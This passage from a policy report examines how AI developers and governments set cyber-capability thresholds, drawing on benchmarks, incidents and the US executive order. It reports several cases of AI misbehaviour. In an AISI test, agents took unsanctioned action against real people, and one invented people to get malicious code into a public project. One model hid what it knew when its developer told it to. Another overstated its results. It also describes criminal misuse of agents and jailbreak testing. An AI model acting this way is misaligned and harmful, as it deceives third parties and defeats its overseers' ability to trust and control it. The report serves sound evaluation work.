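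They then break the attack into steps, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every one. Small improvements therefore multiply. An attack with five steps that each work 46% of the time succeeds about 2% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 50%, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time, which is the increase in the example.

To estimate how AI changes each factor, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, one made of puzzles and the other of real vulnerabilities. They asked nine security experts what attackers could achieve with a model able to solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The experts covered only one scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible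 answers.

The models suggest that AI available at the time increased losses in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. If that is right, companies whose thresholds cover only help for novices miss part of the danger.

The estimates are uncertain, though. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, attempts and damage than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates were therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which thresholds are meant to identify. The simulated experts predicted lower losses than the human experts did and were more confident. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the estimates for tricking people are based on scores for hacking software. Murray and colleagues advise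 against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network, which is more flexible than multiplying four separate numbers because it captures how the variables affect one another. Murray and colleagues use a basic form of this method. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. For example, one arrow might run from the quality of the malicious code that a model writes to the chance that an attack succeeds, and another from that chance to the number of people who think attacking is worthwhile. If a new test shows that the code has improved, the other two estimates change too.

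The estimates would come from past incidents, academic research, tests of models and expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a set of imaginary observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. For example, an expert might put the success rate of an attack at 30% and give that estimate the weight of 10 observations. If defenders then record 40 real attempts and four successes, the combined estimate is seven out of 50, or 14%. Real data soon outweigh the expert's opinion when there are enough incidents to count, but nobody has 40 examples of a catastrophic attack on a power grid. For the events that matter most, the network would still depend mainly on the expert's guess.

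### Attacks on record

Real attacks provide some evidence about who benefits from AI. Jackson and colleagues summarise two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave the agent a cover story, and the agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into networks, gathered passwords, wrote malware, stole data and drafted ransom notes demanding up to $500,000.

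In the second case, which Anthropic reported that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to spy on technology companies and government agencies. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work with little supervision. Anthropic said the group attacked about 30 targets and succeeded against a few. It also found that the model's output sometimes overstated its results, for example by listing passwords that did not work.

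Amazon's security team reported a third case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal with modest skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker looked for firewalls that were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords, and did not exploit any flaws in the firewalls themselves. When a victim had better defences, the attacker usually moved on.

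These cases are good evidence that low-skilled attackers can now break into many poorly defended organisations at once, but they do not show a beginner using AI to find a zero-day or defeat a hardened target. The firewall campaign therefore falls below Amazon's threshold, which requires help with discovering new vulnerabilities. The extortion campaign arguably reaches Microsoft's High level, depending on whether stealing data from 17 organisations counts as "highly disruptive". The espionage campaign involved a capable group that used AI to save labour, so it is not evidence about beginners.

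The criminals' uplift is harder to estimate because there is no comparison group, and the extortionist might have managed some of the attacks with tools bought from other criminals. The cases are also a skewed sample because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. Its reports leave out attackers who were more careful or who ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

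Jackson and colleagues think that companies concentrate too much on new and spectacular capabilities, and could miss the effect of AI on ordinary attacks. The extortion case shows how the harm from such attacks could add up. If all 17 victims had paid the maximum, the attacker would have collected $8.5 million, far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But 2,000 criminals who did the same every month for a year would collect about $200 billion. This is an extreme case, since most victims would pay less or nothing, but much smaller losses would still be serious. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether a threshold should count the combined effect of many novices or only what one attacker could do. Google's phrase "additional expected harm" seems to include the combined effect, whereas Amazon's wording describes a single attacker.

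### Should thresholds have numbers?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and phrases such as "may consider" that left them free to decide later.

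The scores are based on what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do. They also reflect SaferAI's view of good practice. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also led the work on the nine quantitative models, so it is unsurprising that it marks companies down for a lack of numbers. But a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its peers would have scored 54%, so a demanding standard only partly explains the low scores.

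Jackson and colleagues also object that thresholds give a yes-or-no answer to a question about probability, and often leave unspecified whether the user is a novice or an expert. Only a few companies use figures. Besides Magic's tenfold reduction in cost, Meta refers to vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity, but later dropped the figure.

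The best argument for keeping thresholds qualitative is that the available numbers are too imprecise. In the example with 150 attackers, if the estimates of attackers, attempts and success rate could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true loss could be anywhere from $13 million to $152 million. A company with a limit of $50 million could then choose estimates that put its model above or below the limit. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A numerical limit would not remove that judgement and might only make the result look more objective than it is. A fixed figure can also become obsolete or encourage a company to aim just below it.

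These are good reasons not to base a release on a calculated annual loss, but they don't justify leaving out the attacker, the target or the baseline, which a company can specify without estimating any probabilities. For example, it could set its threshold at a model that enables most people with a year of programming experience and no security training to break into a fully patched hospital network within a month, when almost none could do so without generative AI. Evaluators could test that in a trial, and outsiders could argue about the result. Amazon already does part of this by describing a moderately skilled attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote most of these thresholds, suggests that companies should try to agree on what "significant" uplift means.

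## The UK AI Security Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory: from test scores to a judgement

Most developers' cyber thresholds contain no numbers, so somebody has to decide whether a set of test results amounts to "significant" uplift or success against "hardened" targets. Outside the companies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes findings on what models can do but has set no public threshold. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute in China, has proposed extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 40% of a public set of hacking puzzles.

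### AISI's expert tasks and simulated attack

AISI's job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In cyber it uses 96 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. The lowest level suits someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks need one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

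AISI also runs The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Models usually get ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. The model was also the first to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

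OpenAI caught up within weeks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of 30 April, in which OpenAI's model scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a little below AISI's first figure for that model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and reports that it finished the range in two of ten attempts.

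These gaps are too small to rank the two models. If both had a 25% chance of finishing the range, their scores out of ten would still differ by at least one about four times in five. AISI's later results also show how quickly such a comparison goes out of date:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Finished The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 |
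| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Best closed model tested by then | July | 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |

The last two rows come from a joint assessment with the US testing centre, published by CAISI (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack only once, but its Beijing developer, Moonshot AI, later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. That makes the result more important, because anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that sometimes completes the whole attack. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. That gap is within the lag of four to seven months that AISI had estimated for the previous leading open-weight models.

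The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and its designers built in a route that works. The model also faces no penalty for being noisy. An agent that guessed a thousand passwords in a minute would set off alarms at a well-run hospital, but in The Last Ones it can continue. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, and says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended one.

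AISI leaves the next step to others. It informs the government, and the National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice to businesses. This spares AISI from defending an obsolete threshold, but no result automatically triggers action. The UK had no public threshold when Mythos Preview finished the range, so nobody could say whether the model had crossed one.

### Shanghai's warning lines

The Shanghai laboratory divides models into three zones. A green model can go into routine use with monitoring, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red one should not be developed or deployed further until its developer has reduced the risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets the boundary between green and yellow for cyber uplift at a "safety score" of 0.6 on CyBench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions.

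The safety score is one minus the share of puzzles solved. A model that solves 16 of the 40 scores exactly 0.6, so the warning begins at 17. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the 18 models tested in 2025, solving ten puzzles for a score of 0.75. The laboratory set a similar line, at a safety score of 0.5, for autonomy on PACEbench, its own benchmark of attacks on web services with real, known flaws. The best model there scored 0.58.

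Anyone can repeat the test and check the verdict, which most company thresholds don't allow. But the laboratory based its thresholds on its own test results, without showing that a model that solves 17 puzzles is much more dangerous than one that solves 16. The thresholds are also recommendations, so developers can ignore them.

CyBench is also an odd choice for measuring uplift, because the model works on the puzzles without a person. Tutor, the hypothetical coach for beginners, might fail all 40 puzzles and still be rated green, however much it helps them.

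Shanghai AI Laboratory did not set a numerical value for its red line. It thought existing benchmarks were too unrealistic to show whether a model could cause real-world destruction, and wanted security professionals to make the final judgement.

In February, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They still saw a "capability ceiling" on CyBench, where models failed puzzles that needed long planning or difficult reverse engineering. They also expanded PACEbench to 32 environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest weighted score, 33.5%, and no model completed a full chain of attacks from one machine to the next.

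The best PACEbench result in 2025 was 41.7%, from an older Claude model. The laboratory then added harder environments and changed how much each type counted, so the decline does not mean that models had become worse at hacking. Under the 2025 weighting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 38% on the new environments. A line at 0.5 therefore represents a different level of capability each time the benchmark changes.

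The update also gives inconsistent results for the test that comes closest to attacking a hardened target. The text says that no model got past an up-to-date web firewall, but the table of scores shows three models beating one of the three firewalls. A regulator would need to resolve this discrepancy before using the score to judge whether models can defeat maintained defences.

### When the score is wrong

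Two months after the update, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved every CyBench puzzle that Anthropic gave it, which is a safety score of zero. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have solved almost all of it, and their scores no longer distinguish them.

The Shanghai line is still useful after saturation, because it gives a warning when a weaker model, perhaps an open-weight one, improves from 30% to 45%. The leading models have already crossed it, though, and CyBench cannot show how much closer the next one is to the red line. For that, the laboratory would need a harder benchmark and a new threshold.

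AISI is also running out of hard tasks. It estimates the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a length.

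AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend but would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Contamination usually causes the opposite error, a score that is too high. CyBench's puzzles come from past competitions, whose players often publish their solutions, and the Shanghai laboratory gave its agents unrestricted internet access. A model might remember an answer or look it up. If it could solve 15 puzzles by skill and had memorised two more, it would cross the line without the ability the line is supposed to mark. The immediate result would be some unnecessary safeguards. But contamination can also hide later progress, since a successor that solved the same 17 puzzles by skill would get the same score. OpenAI replaced ExploitBench with newer flaws partly for this reason.

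The test harness can raise or lower a model's score. In the Shanghai tests, each model had one run at each puzzle, with a limit of 30 messages and three answers, and even strong models sometimes ran out of messages. Suppose a model always solves ten of the 40 puzzles and has a 5% chance of solving each of the others. With one run at each puzzle, it would solve 11 or 12 on average, about 29%, and be rated green. With five runs at each, the same model would solve about 17, or 42%, and be rated yellow. A numerical threshold therefore means little unless the number of attempts is fixed, and attackers will not keep to that number.

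### A small model in a good harness

Riegler and colleagues built an experiment around this problem. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it, and had a very small language model look for them. The model has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. They put the model in a harness with rules for spotting dangerous code, handmade inputs likely to cause crashes, and a standard tool that detects memory errors while a program runs.

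The whole system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers switched off the handmade parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws. It pointed to two of the faulty lines and correctly named the type of flaw for only one. Conventional software had done almost all the work, so a headline saying that a tiny AI model had found all nine flaws would have been badly misleading. An early version of the test produced a false score of 100% because the scoring code was reading the answers from comments in the program.

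They also cite a larger study in which one model's success rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the harness. With an open-weight model, the same method found ten zero-days in a browser.

They conclude that governments restrict models even though the capability belongs to the whole system. They point to June 2026, when the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks. By Anthropic's account, the cause was a prompt asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find those flaws too. There was no agreed way to measure how much the model, the prompt and the task had each contributed, but the government could restrict only the model.

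Measures of safeguards can mislead in a similar way. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 attack prompts each to two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An AI judge decided that 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had worked, but when one of the researchers read the replies, none contained usable harmful instructions. The researcher found such instructions in 45.8% of GPT-4o's replies. A rule that rejected any model with a judged success rate above 30% would have rejected both. The exact rates depend on one person's reading, although three automated graders using a stricter test also found GPT-4o much worse.

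Riegler and colleagues accept the objection that restricting a model still gives defenders time, but argue that it gives them less than policymakers think, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. However, OpenAI also controlled access to GPT-5.5, so defenders still had a head start, which weakens this argument.

Another objection is that building a good harness takes expertise, so an ordinary criminal would still need a frontier model. The researchers' own harness took months of work, and their small model failed without it. They reply that cyber policy is mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it. This is a good answer for the most capable attackers, but it is less convincing for beginners, who are the focus of most company thresholds.

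Riegler and colleagues concede that a single small program with planted flaws proves little about software in general, and base their argument on the gap between nine and zero. The main limit of their experiment is that they did not vary the size of the model. A much stronger model needs less help, and Mythos Preview completed AISI's longest tasks in a simple harness. At the frontier, restricting the model therefore still removes much of the capability. Riegler and colleagues call such restrictions necessary but insufficient, and want anyone who builds a harness and reports a score to assess the whole system as well.

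### Absent, or not found

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. In May, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

Even without a new version, ten failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do something. A model that finishes a range 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 35% of tests. Kimi K3 may be such a model, and with slightly worse luck its testers would have reported that it never finished The Last Ones. An attacker who could make 50 attempts with such a model would almost certainly succeed at least once. AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at $85, and at that price 50 attempts would cost $4,250. But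 real defenders might notice the early failures, which is another reason why results from a range without defenders are hard to interpret.

A failure is even harder to interpret when the model makes partial progress. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the FrontierCyber challenges but made meaningful progress on them.

Testers can be more confident that a capability they did not find is absent if they gave the model everything a real attacker would have, but testing this way has become dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to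 a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In some of those runs, a faulty prompt had made it appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. Failure under those conditions would have provided very little evidence about the model's ability, but the attempted deception was behaviour that a count of captured flags would have missed. AISI is now tightening restrictions on internet access in its cyber ranges and adding live monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but tests that give a model fewer routes to its goal may also show less of what it can do.

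In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument typically uses tasks that are easier than a real attack, because a model that cannot solve a beginner's puzzle even with a good harness is unlikely to break into a bank's network. This was persuasive when the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. Once models can complete expert tasks, the evaluator has to show that a model fails at something close to a real attack, where failure has many possible explanations besides a lack of capability.

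Developers have therefore begun to act when they "cannot rule out" a capability. Anthropic did so for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for cyber with Astra in August 2026. The Shanghai laboratory used the same reasoning in 2025. Its tests placed every model on the safe side of both its cyber lines, but it could not rule out that some had crossed into the yellow zone, and it advised developers to strengthen safeguards for models that came close.

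Requiring safeguards whenever tests fail to rule out danger gives a developer a reason to pay for better tests, because bad testing leaves the model restricted. If safeguards were required only when tests proved that a model was dangerous, a developer could avoid them by testing badly.

The drawback is that a developer may never be able to rule out a capability in a strong model, and can then decide how much doubt is acceptable. It could limit that discretion by stating in advance what evidence would be enough. For instance, it might clear a model only if three outside teams, each with a month and a well-funded attacker's budget, all failed to get the model to produce a working exploit for a current browser.

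## The United States: a classified threshold set by the National Security Agency

The US government has classified its hacking benchmark and threshold, whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory published both its tests and the scores at which it recommends extra safeguards. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials test AI models against the benchmark, and a model that reaches the threshold can become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, makes the final decision. Developers can then choose whether to let the government examine the model before release.

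### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop the benchmark and the threshold. It does not define the "advanced cyber capabilities" they had to assess, so the benchmark could cover uplift, autonomy or both. They must also "maintain" the benchmark, but the order sets no review date and does not require changes to be announced.

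The order leaves unclear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both, because it mentions the threshold for designating a model and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Tech Policy Press takes this to include the decision on individual models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the national standards institute, NIST. The director must consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but does not need their agreement.

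Crossing the threshold places no obligation on the developer. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. They get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, so a hospital that runs Tern, the hypothetical document reader, might get help finding Tern's flaws.

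The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to the section itself and leaves the government's other powers intact. Later that month, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini writes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that this effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. A developer that knows this may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review.

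### From at least 90 days to at most 30

The speed at which Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit flaws alarmed officials and prompted the order, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). In early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting every new model. By 20 May it had a narrower draft, under which developers would voluntarily share their most capable models with the government at least 90 days before public release.

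Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and feared it would hurt American companies competing with China, as CyberScoop reported. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Sacks then secured the shorter period, and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the ban on licensing (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The signed order was otherwise almost identical to the draft, according to LaCasse, who writes for an association of privacy professionals. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

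The draft set a minimum period for government access before public release, whereas the order sets a maximum period before release to trusted partners. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government would have had access by 3 August under the draft. It can get access on 1 September at the earliest under the order, which is still two months before the public does.

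Thirty days is long enough for many tests. OpenAI concluded after a few days of evaluations that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and Astra took 41 hours to produce a working exploit for a public browser. But thirty days is too short for a controlled uplift trial such as RAND's, which took about eight months from start to publication, so the NSA would need quicker and less direct evidence to judge how much a model helps beginners.

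### A framework that companies had to memorise

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. However, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official who said the administration would not necessarily broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

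On 4 August, officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Attendees could not scan or photograph it. A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that they were essentially working from memory.

*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who recalled that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions, and in September one source summed up the government's position as "you know what I mean".

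The first condition is clear but hard to justify. It excludes open-weight models, for which a review before release matters most, even if the NSA's benchmark shows that they are dangerous. Officials could reply that Chinese developers would not volunteer anyway, and Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3. But American companies release open-weight models too.

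Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Such a review would probably have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation. The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days and requires detailed logs. Nolan interprets this in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) as a limit on the developer's own staff. If so, it would reduce the risks of internal use for at most a month.

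Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Being excluded might also help them, since they can release models without a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

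The administration has since asked companies for more cooperation without turning the framework into law. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In mid-October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began a 120-day effort to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force plans a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, but that it discussed no new rules at its first meeting.

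The government may already be doing more than the order describes. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them. The order gives officials no power to reject a model, so either the developers agreed or officials relied on some other power. Outsiders cannot tell which.

### CAISI's testing agreements

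The government was testing models by agreement long before the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute assess their models, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests on a model from each company, including tests on hacking puzzles. In May 2026 the institute, which had become CAISI, made similar arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to California Insider.

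These agreements showed that companies would open their models to officials without a law requiring it. But they set out no response if CAISI found a model dangerous. The order added a threshold and gave the decision to the NSA. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. The NSA does know more about attacking hardened targets than a civilian office does, but CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results in July. A civilian body can therefore run at least some of the necessary tests in public and leave those that depend on classified knowledge to the NSA.

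### How much needs to be secret?

One argument for secrecy is that a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could train its model to fail the questions on a public test while keeping its other abilities. This is a realistic worry, because Astra could hide what it knew when OpenAI told it to. It matters less in a voluntary system, where a developer can avoid the test by not submitting the model. Secret questions also prevent contamination, which was partly why OpenAI replaced ExploitBench.

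The second argument is that the benchmark may contain offensive knowledge. The NSA could test models on zero-days that nobody else has found. No model could have memorised the answers, and the tasks would be close to real attacks, but publishing them would reveal the flaws to every attacker. Some results could also be sensitive, such as a finding that a model can break into a particular kind of power station.

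Both arguments support hiding the questions but give little reason to hide a description of the threshold. OpenAI has published its definition of Critical, which nobody can use to break into a computer. A published threshold might encourage a company to stop just below it, but if the company holds back a dangerous ability as a result, the threshold has served its purpose.

The congressional intelligence committees and the NSA's inspector general can examine the agency's classified programmes, but critics object that nobody outside the government can check its work. Independent researchers are often the people who notice technical mistakes. Anyone can spot the discrepancy in the Shanghai laboratory's firewall results, but only a few people with security clearances could find a similar error in the NSA's benchmark.

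The complaint about notice is weaker for most small developers, whose models are far from the frontier. It is stronger for a company close to the threshold, which cannot plan a launch without knowing whether the government will ask for a month's access to the model. The company can ask officials about a model in development, but by then it has already spent much of the development money.

The secrecy could also let officials favour some companies over others. Early access to a covered model is commercially valuable, and the government helps choose who gets it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework that companies left out of the meetings have never seen. None of this shows that officials have favoured anyone, but a company that suspected favouritism could not compare its treatment with a rival's, and the order gives it no right to sue.

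The government could meet most of these objections by publishing the framework, a description of the threshold and the name of each designated model once it is released, while keeping the test questions classified. Outside experts with clearances could check the scoring.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

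A weakness of this kind differs from the flaws that most cyber thresholds describe. Suppose Tern's makers sign every update with a secret key, and hospital computers install only updates with a valid signature. If an attacker found a mathematical way to forge the signature, they could send a malicious update to every hospital, even though Tern's programmers had made no mistake. Correcting one line of code would not help. The makers would have to replace the signature algorithm and get every hospital to switch. (Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether their findings would allow anything like this.)

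A threshold based on exploits would probably miss a proof that an algorithm is weaker than people thought until someone could use the weakness in an attack. OpenAI's Critical level requires working exploits or a complete attack, and Amazon's threshold requires automated exploitation. Benchmarks built on programming errors, such as ExploitGym, would not detect the ability to find such a proof either.

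The order's phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" is broad enough to include mathematical attacks, and the NSA's codebreakers are well placed to design tests for them. But because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot know whether it includes such tests.

It would also be hard to decide where to set the threshold. Suppose the best known attack on an algorithm is to try all 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, and a model finds a shortcut that needs only 2<sup>100</sup> steps. That attack is 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the shortcut needed 2<sup>70</sup> steps, the same machine would finish in 20 minutes. A threshold based on how much the model improves an attack, like Magic's tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days, would therefore catch many harmless results. A better threshold would consider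 whether anyone has the resources to carry out the improved attack, and whether real systems depend on the algorithm.

Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar distinction. In July it published two attacks found by Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither affected any system in use. In December the companies withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

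VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the US government since the summer, and had told both the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress. The public learned of it only on 2 December, when the NSA urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

Withholding the methods was sensible, and defenders can follow the NSA's advice without them. But the vagueness did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the threat and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Delay is also risky, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption.

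The order did little to govern any of this. Its access period depends on a planned release, but these discoveries came from unreleased models. A thief could get the discoveries from the researchers' notes without stealing the model. The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws, but its job is to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities and patches. The order does not require companies to report what their models have found.

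The NSA reportedly went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times' account of the request. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

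Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this argument, although they have not revealed whether they found the same ones. Still, a delay could be valuable because both companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards, and many hospitals and banks will need longer. Restricting the work to a small team would reduce the risk of theft while letting defenders learn which algorithms to replace first. The order gives the NSA no power to require this, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

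## The European Union and California: legal duties triggered by training compute

The European Union and California have binding laws with published thresholds, whereas Executive Order 14409 has a secret threshold and lets developers decline a review. The EU and California thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how well the model can hack.

Both laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover, then require the developer of a covered model to write and follow its own capability or risk thresholds. Legislators therefore did not have to define a dangerous level of hacking skill. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Californian version as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims. The approach comes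 from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote before the state passed its law.

### The European Union

The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Because such capabilities are hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has them.

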